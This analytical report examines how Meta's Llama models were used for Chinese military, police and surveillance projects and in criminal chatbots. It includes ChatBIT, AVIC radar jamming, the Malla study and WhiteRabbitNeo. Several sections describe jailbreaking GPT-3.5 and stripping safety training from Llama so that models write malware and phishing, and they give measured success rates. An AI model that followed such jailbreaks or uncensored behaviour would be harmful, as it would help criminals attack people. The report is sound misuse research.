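For example, suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland" and a model writes "The laboratory is in Virginia". Four of the five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 80%. Three of the four pairs of adjacent words match, so ROUGE-2 is 75%. ROUGE-L is 80% and BLEU is about 67%. The answer scores high even though it gets the only important fact wrong. Another model might write "Its headquarters are at Adelphi", a town in Maryland. That is correct for the US Army Research Laboratory, but it scores zero on all four metrics because it shares no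 words with the reference.

ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna on all four measures:

| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.3909 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.2079 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.2562 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.5939 |

If the researchers used the common scale from 0 to 100, these leads are about two or three points. A gain of two points is large for a model that scores 5 but small for one that scores 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military topics, but the scores are weak support for this. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would teach a model to phrase its answers like those dialogues, which would raise its word overlap even if it made just as many factual mistakes.

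According to Cheung, the researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna on two sample questions. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account of the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. The other question was about "combat power contribution rate" and its connection to combat effectiveness, which are terms for evaluating weapons systems. ChatBIT analyzed them in depth, while Vicuna explained them only superficially.

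These examples suggest that fine-tuning taught ChatBIT some facts and specialist vocabulary, as it normally does. But the authors chose the examples, and two answers are little evidence of how often ChatBIT is right. Vicuna was also easy to beat, because nobody had trained it for military questions and, according to Chinese researchers whom Cheung cites, Llama models are weak in Chinese. A more useful test for an intelligence analyst would be whether ChatBIT finds correct answers faster or more often than a search engine does, but the published results don't cover this.

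### The 90 percent claim

Some of the coverage credited ChatBIT with a much more impressive result. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* puts ChatBIT at around 90% of GPT-4's performance. That figure originally described a different model, Vicuna, and didn't compare it with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model when Vicuna came out.

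The Vicuna team put 80 questions to five chatbots, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play and coding. It then showed the answers in pairs to GPT-4, which was not one of the five, and had it score each answer out of 10. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna got 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of ChatGPT's score. In the comparison with Google's Bard, it got about 99% of Bard's score. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

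The confusion probably began with the title of Vicuna's announcement, which contains both "Impressing GPT-4" and "90%* ChatGPT Quality". Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, then applied the 90% figure to ChatBIT itself.

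Even a correct figure for Vicuna wouldn't have applied to ChatBIT. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on word overlap in answers about military matters, whereas the 92% came from GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna's answers to general questions. A model can easily do better than Vicuna on the first measure and worse on the second. There appears to be no published comparison of ChatBIT with GPT-4.

### Whether anyone used it

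Pomfret and Pang reported that the researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service. They could not confirm its capabilities or computing power, and the Chinese defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not respond to their questions. In a passage Pomfret and Pang quote from the paper, the researchers say they expect ChatBIT to be useful for intelligence analysis and that, after further refinement, they will explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Haver lists all four as tasks the researchers claimed their model could support, which makes plans sound like existing abilities.

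Cheung reports that the military researchers who built ChatBIT saw its performance as proof that it was ready to answer military questions, analyze situations and support operations. Haver warns that developers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Even if ChatBIT was ready, that would not mean it was in use. Haver concludes that it is unclear how far the PLA will adopt generative AI for intelligence, or how well it will work.

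At least one of the authors continued similar work. In December 2024, six weeks after the Reuters story, Geng's center at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Geng was the first-named inventor. Haver reports that the application mentions Llama along with several other models, some of them Chinese, so the publicity doesn't seem to have discouraged Geng from considering Meta's models. The application describes a design, though, and is not evidence that anybody was using ChatBIT.

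### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That policy probably wasn't the one that applied, though. It was part of the Llama 2 license, while the first LLaMA's ban on military purposes was in the license itself. Either way, her conclusion that the use was unauthorized holds.

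In a statement printed by Pakistan Today, a Meta spokesperson also called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American open model irrelevant, because China is already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. The model was outdated, since Meta had released Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 by the time Reuters published its story. "Single" is harder to defend, because the same story describes other Chinese researchers using Llama 2 for electronic warfare. There was also little need for "alleged", since the researchers had named the model in their abstract.

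China's national spending on AI is relevant, but it doesn't show that Llama was useless to this team. Six researchers with a municipal science grant could still find it convenient to start from a free American model, even in a country that invests a trillion dollars in AI. To show that Llama made no difference, Meta would have had to show that the team could have built something about as good without it. That may well be true, but national spending is only indirect evidence for it.

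Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and she questioned what new capabilities the researchers had achieved. She was right to doubt the capabilities, given how thin the published tests are. But the comparison of data sizes is misleading, because fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training. The Vicuna team fine-tuned LLaMA on fewer than 100,000 conversations and got a chatbot that GPT-4 rated much better than plain LLaMA.

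### Cheung's case against license terms

Cheung sees ChatBIT as an example of what goes wrong when companies release technology openly and trust users to follow the rules. Meta expressly prohibited military use, but researchers from the PLA used Llama for it anyway, and Meta had no practical way to hold them accountable. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight to prevent strategic misuse.

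There is a strong case that the license did not deter the researchers. Their paper in a Chinese defense journal identified the model and listed their names and institutions.

The example only partly fits his argument, because Meta did not rely on trust alone with the first LLaMA. It controlled who could have the weights until they leaked. If the ChatBIT team used a leaked copy, access controls failed as well as license terms. The same ban may deter companies, which have more to lose, but the ChatBIT case doesn't show how many obeyed it.

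Cheung also says that China's adaptations of Llama are improving its national defense capabilities. ChatBIT does little to support this wider claim. The published evidence on ChatBIT is a small lead in word overlap and two good answers, with no sign that a military unit benefited. Cheung doesn't explain how stronger oversight would affect weights that people have already downloaded. Oversight could affect later releases, for example if a government required companies to keep some models closed, but this would hurt everyone else who uses such models.

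### How ChatBIT compares with Meta's predictions

Meta's formal risk assessments did not cover uses like ChatBIT. For the first LLaMA, Meta tested toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and published nothing on how useful the model might be to an army or an intelligence service. Even if the researchers used Llama 2 instead, Meta's brief weapons tests for that model did not cover intelligence work.

Meta's finding that LLaMA often got facts wrong is relevant to ChatBIT, though it wasn't a prediction of misuse. Zhang and colleagues thought the same weakness made general models unsuitable for their work. Meta was right about the defect, and it probably made the model less useful to military analysts as well as to everyone else.

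ChatBIT doesn't test Zuckerberg's argument that closing American models would not keep them from China. The researchers used a model they could get for free, which doesn't show what they would have done without it. If they did use a leaked copy, that would be slight evidence for Zuckerberg, because a Chinese team would have obtained a model that Meta had tried to restrict. But Meta had sent those weights to many outside researchers, any of whom could have passed them on. Zuckerberg's argument was about models that never leave a company's own servers, which are much harder to obtain.

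## Chinese research on Llama for radar jamming, troop simulation, policing and surveillance

ChatBIT got most of the attention in November 2024, but Pomfret and Pang, and also Cheung, reported on other Chinese work that applied Llama to radar jamming, simulated battles and policing. Less than four months later, OpenAI described a social media monitoring tool whose code contained references to Llama 3.1. These projects were at very different stages, and some were little more than ideas, so "using" Llama does not describe them all equally well.

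### Radar jamming at AVIC

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) is a state-owned aircraft maker that the United States has designated as having ties to the PLA. In October 2024, the *Journal of Detection & Control* published a study by Peng Haojie and three co-authors on self-defense jamming in air combat. Pomfret and Pang attribute the study to two AVIC researchers, so the other two may have worked elsewhere.

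An aircraft jams in self-defense by transmitting radio signals to stop a hostile radar from tracking it. It can drown out the radar's echo with noise, or send false echoes so that the radar shows aircraft that aren't there. The best method depends on the radar and the distance, and can change within seconds if the other side switches frequency or maneuvers.

According to Cheung, the researchers split this problem into two levels. At the upper level, Llama 2 chose the settings for disrupting the enemy radar. At the lower level, a reinforcement-learning agent carried out the jamming and adjusted it in real time as the adversary moved. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error, gradually favoring the actions that earn higher numerical rewards.

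This division of labor makes sense because a large language model is slow but has learned some general facts about radar from text, while a small agent can react quickly but starts out untrained. On its own, the agent may spend thousands of simulated fights on settings that any engineer would have ruled out. If Llama narrows the choice to sensible settings, the agent has less to learn.

In one simulation, the combination raised the reward score by about 25–31%. Cheung takes this to mean that the agent jammed successfully more often and wasted fewer actions. That may be right within the simulation, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers awarded points. In its simplest form, the score for one simulated fight is the sum of the rewards at each step:

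R = r1 + r2 + ... + rT

where r1 is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. Suppose the agent gets 1 point each time the radar loses track of the aircraft and loses 0.1 points for each useless transmission. Without Llama, it breaks the tracking 10 times and makes 20 useless transmissions, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8. With Llama, it still breaks the tracking 10 times but makes no useless transmissions, so it scores 10. That is a 25% rise, although the aircraft escaped the radar no more often than before.

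The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had given the agent another 92 points for finishing each fight, the same improvement would have raised its score from 100 to 102, or only 2%.

The AVIC result therefore shows that the agent got better at whatever the researchers rewarded, not that an aircraft would be 25% harder to track or shoot down. Agents sometimes learn to exploit quirks in a simulated radar's rules that no real radar shares. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar simulation, in which a language model planned the flight paths of an opposing drone. The model often earned higher rewards than fixed paths did, but the researchers say this does not imply "real-world superiority".

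It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Llama in particular. Cheung mentions no comparison with another language model or with a simple list of rules for choosing the settings, either of which might have helped the agent just as much.

Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* gives a more dramatic account of what is probably the study that Cheung describes. It describes a language model that can command a drone to attack enemy radar and that made better decisions in tests than experienced human experts. AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University collaborated on the project. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* adds that the researchers published in the *Journal of Detection & Control* on 24 October. The journal, month and subject all match those of the study in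 Cheung's account.

The Decoder's account differs in some details. In it, reinforcement learning comes first and processes the drone's sensor data, which the system then turns into text for the language model. The system converts the model's decisions into commands to the jammer and can change its plan up to ten times per second. The researchers also trained the model on classified combat logs, weapons inventories and military manuals. The Decoder doesn't name the model, so it would be risky to credit Llama with beating human experts. It reports that the project was still in testing, which fits Cheung's account of a simulation.

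The Llama 2 policy clearly forbade AVIC's radar-jamming work, since jamming a radar so that a fighter survives air combat is warfare on any reading. But Meta had not assessed this danger. Even a thorough test of cyberattacks would have missed it, because jamming interferes with a radio receiver and doesn't require breaking into a computer. The safety training probably wouldn't have prevented the work either, because a request to choose numbers for a simulation looks nothing like the hostile prompts that Meta's testers wrote.

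Researchers at the Chengdu institute have also used models other than Llama. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, an undated paper by Zou, Ding and colleagues from the institute and Zhejiang University, reports using general-purpose models, GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, to coordinate a group of simulated machines. The researchers described the situation to the models in text and turned the replies into orders. If the GPT model was one that OpenAI runs on its own servers, this slightly supports Zuckerberg's view that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China. But he was mainly worried about China stealing a closed model's weights, which is much harder than sending it questions.

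### Simulated troops at NORINCO

At a systems engineering conference in August 2024, three researchers presented a paper on using large language models in computer-generated forces. According to Cheung, they were from a science institute under China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), an arms maker sanctioned by the US.

Computer-generated forces are the soldiers, vehicles and units that software controls in a military simulation. They let an officer practice against an enemy battalion without needing hundreds of people to play it. Programmers traditionally write rules for them, such as "if you come under fire, take cover". After a few sessions, a trainee can learn to predict such an opponent, which makes the practice less useful.

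The NORINCO researchers proposed that models such as Llama 2 could help simulated units with both overall planning and combat. In planning, the model would use data about the environment to help units make decisions that suit their mission. In combat, it would supply varied behavior scripts so that units could coordinate and respond to terrain, enemy movements and threats. The paper includes a diagram of a loop for training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest version.

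Cheung also cites the paper in his account of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In a military simulation, officers could judge whether a unit behaved realistically. This could make the simulated enemy more convincing, but it would also build in any mistaken beliefs the officers had about how a real enemy fights.

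This work seems to have been a proposal, perhaps with an early prototype. Cheung writes that the researchers "have been exploring" the idea and that it could improve the PLA's training and operations. He gives no results, not even a reward score like AVIC's. To show that Llama helped, the researchers would have to train some officers against ordinary simulated forces and others against forces simulated with Llama, then test both groups against an opponent that neither had met.

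Using an unreliable model in a simulation is fairly low-risk, since the instructor can restart the exercise if Llama gives an obviously bad order. Subtler mistakes could do more harm, because trainees might get used to an enemy that behaves in ways no real army would.

Meta's ban is slightly less clear here than for AVIC, because a simulation doesn't injure anyone. But an arms maker helping to train an army is so obviously a military use that Meta is very unlikely to have meant to allow it. Meta published no test of whether Llama 2 could plan a battle or control simulated troops, so its assessments didn't cover this use either.

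### Police research and the Yueqing study

Cheung draws on two Chinese papers from 2024 about "smart policing", the use of data and AI in police work. Xu Weijun and two co-authors published theirs in June in *China Security and Protection*. Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang published theirs in August in the *Journal of Zhejiang Police College*, and drew on the experience of police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

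Most of the tasks Cheung lists are office work. Llama could extract the important facts from reports, summarize incidents and sort them by type, which would leave officers more time for emergencies. It could also help the police decide which calls to answer first. The data is more worrying because it could include social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. If Llama can pull names and places out of a burglary report, it could also help the police work out who attended a protest.

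It is unclear whether any police force has relied on Llama for this. Cheung uses "deployed" in the heading of his section on policing and electronic warfare, but he describes the benefits as theoretical and says implementation is being studied, for instance in Yueqing. Pomfret and Pang write that a June paper, probably Xu's, described how Llama "had been used" to process large amounts of data and improve police decisions. The title of the Yueqing paper refers to the force's "practical exploration" of AI, so the police there had probably tried something. The evidence supports little more than research, possibly with a local trial, and doesn't establish that officers used Llama on real cases.

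Cheung calls the model an effective tool for data-driven law enforcement but cites no measurements. Error rates would be especially important here because if a model invents a detail in an incident summary, the police might suspect the wrong person, and nobody may check the original report. Cheung also cites the Yueqing paper's complaint that Llama's training data is too general for specialized work. The paper apparently didn't consider the model ready to use without changes.

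Neither Cheung nor Pomfret and Pang identify the version of Llama. Xu's paper came out in June 2024, so it can't be about Llama 3.1, which Meta released in late July. Cheng and Ye's paper appeared in August, which would have left very little time to try Llama 3.1 and write about it. Both papers probably concern Llama 3 or an earlier version.

Whether Meta had forbidden the work depends on the version of Llama used. The license for the first LLaMA banned surveillance, including research on it. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies do not mention surveillance or police work, but they forbid using the model for espionage, to break the law or to violate other people's rights. A police force that summarizes burglary reports does none of these. A force that uses Llama to track peaceful protesters violates their rights by most international standards, but it could say it was following Chinese law. Police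 work is probably the only use in this group that Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit.

Meta did not assess state surveillance, so its assessments are of little help in judging any of these versions. The first LLaMA did poorly on a test of religious bias, which is a reason for concern if police use it to decide who looks suspicious, but the test didn't involve anything like police files. Meta's red-teamers tried to get Llama 2 to reveal private information, which is a different problem from police giving the model private information they already hold.

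### Peer Review, a tool for watching protests abroad

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI called the group "Peer Review" because its members promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. They wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours, and OpenAI concluded that they probably operated from China. The volume and variety of their requests suggested that people were typing them by hand, although several people may have shared one account.

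They used ChatGPT for ordinary office tasks, such as looking up American think tanks and politicians in the United States, Australia and Cambodia. They had it translate and analyze screenshots of English documents, some of which announced protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. They also had it write comments about US politics and about Chinese dissident groups such as the Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, sometimes in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson". OpenAI could not find these comments online.

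The most important task was writing what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, this tool searched posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

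The link to Llama came from a different account in the same group. Its user had ChatGPT debug and modify code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. The model listed most often in this code for analyzing posts and generating text was "llama3.1:8b", the smallest Llama 3.1 model, run through Ollama. Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on personal computers, and a good home computer can handle a model of that size.

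This is decent evidence that somebody was building a monitoring tool around Llama, but much weaker evidence that the tool worked or that the Chinese state used it. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions of the tool and did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. The claim that intelligence agents received the reports comes from people who were apparently trying to sell the product and so had reason to exaggerate. The tool is best described as a product that its makers were marketing while still developing the code.

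Some coverage was less careful. Nover wrote in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that the program was built on Llama. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* called the builder "a Chinese security operation", although OpenAI had identified only a probable country of origin. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said only that the group "at least mentions" using several models.

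OpenAI competes with Meta and may benefit from a report linking Llama to a Chinese surveillance tool. But it stated the limits of its evidence clearly, and it also disclosed that the tool's makers had used ChatGPT to help write the sales pitches and fix the code. OpenAI found the tool only because of that use. If the makers had debugged the code themselves or with Llama, the tool might never have become public.

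In The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, Meta responded that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including models made in China. A Meta representative again cited China's trillion-dollar investment, as the company had when discussing ChatBIT, and added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones.

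Meta has a better case here than it did with ChatBIT. The account that worked on the monitoring code also referred to DeepSeek and to Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, so its user knew about the alternatives. Reading and summarizing posts is also routine work that many small models can do. Still, the monitoring code named Llama most often. This may have been habit or convenience, but national spending figures don't rule out that Llama suited the job better.

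In the statements The Star printed, Meta didn't say whether such a tool would break its rules. It would probably break the ban on espionage, because the operators claimed to be helping intelligence agents watch protesters in foreign countries. Arguing that reading public posts isn't espionage would be a weak defense for a tool that reports on dissidents to a security service.

Meta had not assessed whether Llama 3.1 would make this kind of surveillance easier. Its usual comparison with a web search wouldn't have been very informative, because anyone can already find and read a public post. A language model lets a small team get through many more posts. If one person can read 1,000 posts a day and a computer running Llama can process one every second, the computer gets through 86,400 a day, and it can also handle languages the person doesn't read. Even if it makes far more mistakes than the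 person, it could point the team to calls for a protest that they would otherwise have missed.

Meta's researchers had warned that people could use Llama 3 to scale up phishing. The user who debugged the monitoring code also had ChatGPT write what looked like an annual performance review, which claimed that the user had written phishing emails for clients in China. OpenAI found no evidence or claim that AI had helped with the emails, so this case doesn't support Meta's prediction.

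Chinese interest in AI for surveillance continued after Peer Review. According to a CNN story carried by KRDO, a later OpenAI report described a user with likely links to a Chinese government entity who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would analyze travel. The request does not show which model the finished tool would run on. Nimmo told CNN that there was a push in China to get better at using AI for large-scale monitoring.

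## Criminal hacking services built on uncensored Llama versions

Since spring 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots that write malware and phishing emails without refusing. Some of these services run on uncensored versions of Llama. Sellers often hide which model they use, so it takes some investigation to identify the services that run on Llama.

### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough investigation, covers 2023. It examined 212 chatbots that help with cybercrime and was presented at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The title is short for "malicious applications of large language models".

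Of the 212, 14 are paid services from underground markets and the other 198 are free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. The researchers counted a suspicious project as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries to a request for malware, a phishing email or a scam website. That is a low bar, and some of the projects' creators may have been curious amateurs.

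To find the paid services, the researchers went through 13,353 listings on nine marketplaces and forums. Only 25 were for malicious chatbots. They obtained copies of nine of the 14 services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, refused to sell after growing suspicious when they asked how well it worked.

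The researchers then worked out which model each chatbot used. Two services came as source code that named the model. Poe and FlowGPT listed the model on each project's page. For services that ran on their own websites, the researchers watched the data passing between the site and their browser.

This left it unclear which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT used. The researchers repeatedly gave 20 malicious coding requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers, and trained a classifier to identify which model had written an answer. It scored 0.87 on both precision (how often it was right when it named a model) and recall (how many of that model's answers it caught).

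The classifier could only choose among those six models, so it would have misidentified a service that used any other model. But its results matched the other clues. For example, FreedomGPT's stated model was called Liberty, and its public code linked to a download of Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, the same model the classifier picked.

Lin and colleagues conclude that EscapeGPT's seller was jailbreaking OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means using prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The name GPT-3.5 appeared in the service's web traffic, and the classifier also identified GPT-3.5 as the underlying model. The study's overview of the services lists EscapeGPT as running on an uncensored model, which readers might take to mean Llama.

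### Llama's share

Lin and colleagues found eight models in all:

| Model | Developer | Paid services | Free projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 3 (BadGPT, EscapeGPT, XXXGPT) | 174 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0 | 6 |
| Davinci-003 | OpenAI | 2 (DarkGPT, Evil-GPT) | 0 |
| Davinci-002 | OpenAI | 1 (WolfGPT) | 0 |
| Claude-instant | Anthropic | 0 | 14 |
| Claude-2-100k | Anthropic | 0 | 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Tap, from Meta's Llama 2 | 1 (FreedomGPT) | 0 |
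| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI, from Meta's LLaMA | 0 | 2 |

These add up to 205 chatbots. Of the remaining seven services, two sold jailbreak prompts and the researchers never obtained the other five. Three of the 205 chatbots (about 1.5%) ran on Llama derivatives, while 186 (about 91%) ran on OpenAI's models.

The low figure partly reflects where and when the researchers looked. People who built a project on Poe or FlowGPT had to choose from the models those sites offered. Meta had released Llama 2 only three months before the search ended in October 2023. Of the seven paid services with a known model, one used Llama, but seven is too few to say much about the market.

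Neither Llama derivative seems to have started as a hacking tool. According to its model card, Luna AI is a chat model that Tap fine-tuned on more than 40,000 long conversations, and the card's sample prompt comes from someone who has trouble making friends. PygmalionAI fine-tuned its model on data that included sexual and other adult content, and people use it for role-play. Lin and colleagues say Pygmalion-13B came from the first LLaMA, but one of their links leads to a model called Pygmalion-2-13B, so the exact version is slightly uncertain.

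FreedomGPT is also only partly a criminal business. It has an ordinary public website as well as a thread on Hack Forums, where Lin and colleagues found it on sale at $10 for 100 messages. Selling a Llama 2 derivative for writing malicious code clearly broke Meta's ban on malware, although Tap's removal of the refusals broke no rule Meta had at the time.

Unlike Meta, OpenAI could shut off models it had released. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 also answered malicious requests freely, but they ran only on OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI retired them on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. FreedomGPT was still running in March. XXXGPT was too, even though it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so a company's control over its model doesn't guarantee that it will notice or stop a particular criminal service.

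### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues gave each chatbot 31 malicious requests, three times each. They checked whether code compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as a valid program, and whether VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, flagged it. They checked whether phishing emails were easy to read and got past a spam filter, and whether phishing pages worked in a browser. They also tested the two Llama derivatives directly. The table gives the share of all answers that passed.

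| Service or model | Built on | Code compiled | Email was readable | Email also passed the spam filter | Phishing page worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomGPT | Llama 2 | 21% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Luna AI, tested directly | Llama 2 | 17% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Pygmalion-13B, tested directly | LLaMA | 47% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 13% | 33% |
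| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Removing Llama's safety training stopped FreedomGPT from refusing requests, but it didn't make the model better at programming. FreedomGPT replied with something formatted as code 90% of the time, and less than a quarter of that code compiled. XXXGPT, which used a jailbreak on GPT-3.5, gave code only 14% of the time because GPT-3.5 still often refused.

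FreedomGPT was also poor value. At a 21% success rate, $10 bought about 21 programs that compiled, or 48 cents each. DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages and its code compiled 65% of the time, so each program that compiled cost about 2.4 cents. FreedomGPT's customers could also have downloaded the Luna AI model for free.

VirusTotal flagged none of the FreedomGPT code that compiled. Antivirus scanners are best at recognizing malware they have seen before, and this code was new, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Some of the code may also have been harmless. Two security professionals reviewed 30 undetected code samples from the various chatbots and found that 26 were malicious, including programs that deleted files or stole browser cookies, and four were harmless.

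In a harder test, Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-center system. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. The researchers then tried these and 17 other programs on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training site, and seven succeeded. All seven came from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which use GPT-3.5.

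The phishing content didn't fool people especially well either. The researchers showed 83 American adults chatbot phishing, phishing from before GPT-3.5 and genuine messages. Participants recognized 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. They recognized 73% of the chatbots' phishing websites and 58% of the older ones. Participants were generally suspicious, mistaking nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing, and they couldn't see sender addresses or links. The results aren't broken down by service, so they don't show how Llama's emails did. Still, they are a reason to doubt that these chatbots wrote more convincing phishing than criminals were already using.

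In tests by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot services of 2023 could produce simple malware and readable emails, but failed when asked for something that worked against a particular real system. For those services, the results don't support the claim in the researchers' introduction that people with limited technical skill can now produce complicated cyberattacks.

The researchers also looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malicious code the chatbots had generated, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely matched their output. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services. The email sample was tiny, and a model's wording varies from one answer to the next, so a match is unlikely unless a criminal makes nearly the same request.

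### Talos on local models and fraud

In 2025 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, described how criminals were using language models. One of its examples is Llama 2 Uncensored, a derivative that anyone can run on a home computer. When Talos prompted it to write a phishing email, it produced one. Despite the similar name, it may not be the same model as the one behind FreedomGPT.

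Talos also points out that many criminals lack the computing power to run the larger, better models at home. This limitation and the amount of fraud in the market for criminal chatbots have led many criminals to jailbreak mainstream models instead. If that is right, criminals often care less about the privacy of running a model at home than about having a better model.

Talos concluded that FraudGPT had no working product. Its seller, who goes by CanadianKingpin12, advertised more than 20 features, from "undetectable" malware to a tool for checking stolen cards. When Talos negotiated for access, the seller provided a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to break through FraudGPT's own login page. Other buyers reported losing money the same way, and Lin and colleagues' failed purchase two years earlier fits this account.

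Criminals may be able to get around the hardware problem by using other people's computers. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of internet-accessible computers running open-weight models. Variants of Llama and Google's Gemma were among the most common models on these computers, and hundreds of installations had no guardrails. The researchers warned that hackers could take over these computers and use them to write spam or phishing messages.

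The researchers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. The story doesn't connect any of the machines to an attack. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for misuse but pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use.

### WhiteRabbitNeo

Talos also names WhiteRabbitNeo as an uncensored model popular with cybercriminals. Its makers intended it for security professionals, who test their employers' systems by attacking them and need a model that will write attack code. Whether it counts as a Llama derivative depends on the version:

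| Version | Parameters (billions) | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | Probably Llama 2 or its programming version, Code Llama |
| 1 | 33 | Probably DeepSeek Coder |
| 2 | 8 | Llama 3 |
| 2 | 8 and 70 | Llama 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder |
| 3 | 7 | Qwen 2.5 Coder |

The model names on WhiteRabbitNeo's Hugging Face list show which base models it used for versions 2 and 2.5. For the first versions, the evidence is the license attached to each. WhiteRabbitNeo released the 13-billion-parameter model under the Llama 2 license and the larger one under DeepSeek Coder's license. The base of a few other early models is unclear.

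By October 2024, WhiteRabbitNeo's makers had moved from Llama to Qwen. *Introducing WhiteRabbitNeo V3* (Vann, 2025) calls Qwen 2.5 Coder a more capable base. Talos doesn't say which version criminals liked, and the newest one when Talos wrote had no connection to Meta. Talos also gives no example of a crime committed with the model. Kindo, the company behind WhiteRabbitNeo, has since renamed it Deep Hat (Kindo, *Deep Hat v2*).

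WhiteRabbitNeo is still important for judging Meta's tests because they didn't cover models fine-tuned for hacking, and WhiteRabbitNeo published two of these within weeks of the Llama 3.1 release. An independent trial of how much those models help people hack would be much more informative than another list of malicious chatbots, but there doesn't seem to be one.

The makers' own evidence is mixed. Vann says earlier versions helped novices compete in hacking contests at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, by guiding them through each step. That would be uplift if the novices did better than they would have without the model, but Vann gives no figures and describes no comparison group. He also reports that version 3 solved 5% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles for AI models, and says this matched or beat much larger models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Version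 3 was trained on over a million question-and-answer pairs, many of them about security, but still failed most of the puzzles when working alone. It might be more helpful to a person who can correct its mistakes.

### Nytheon AI

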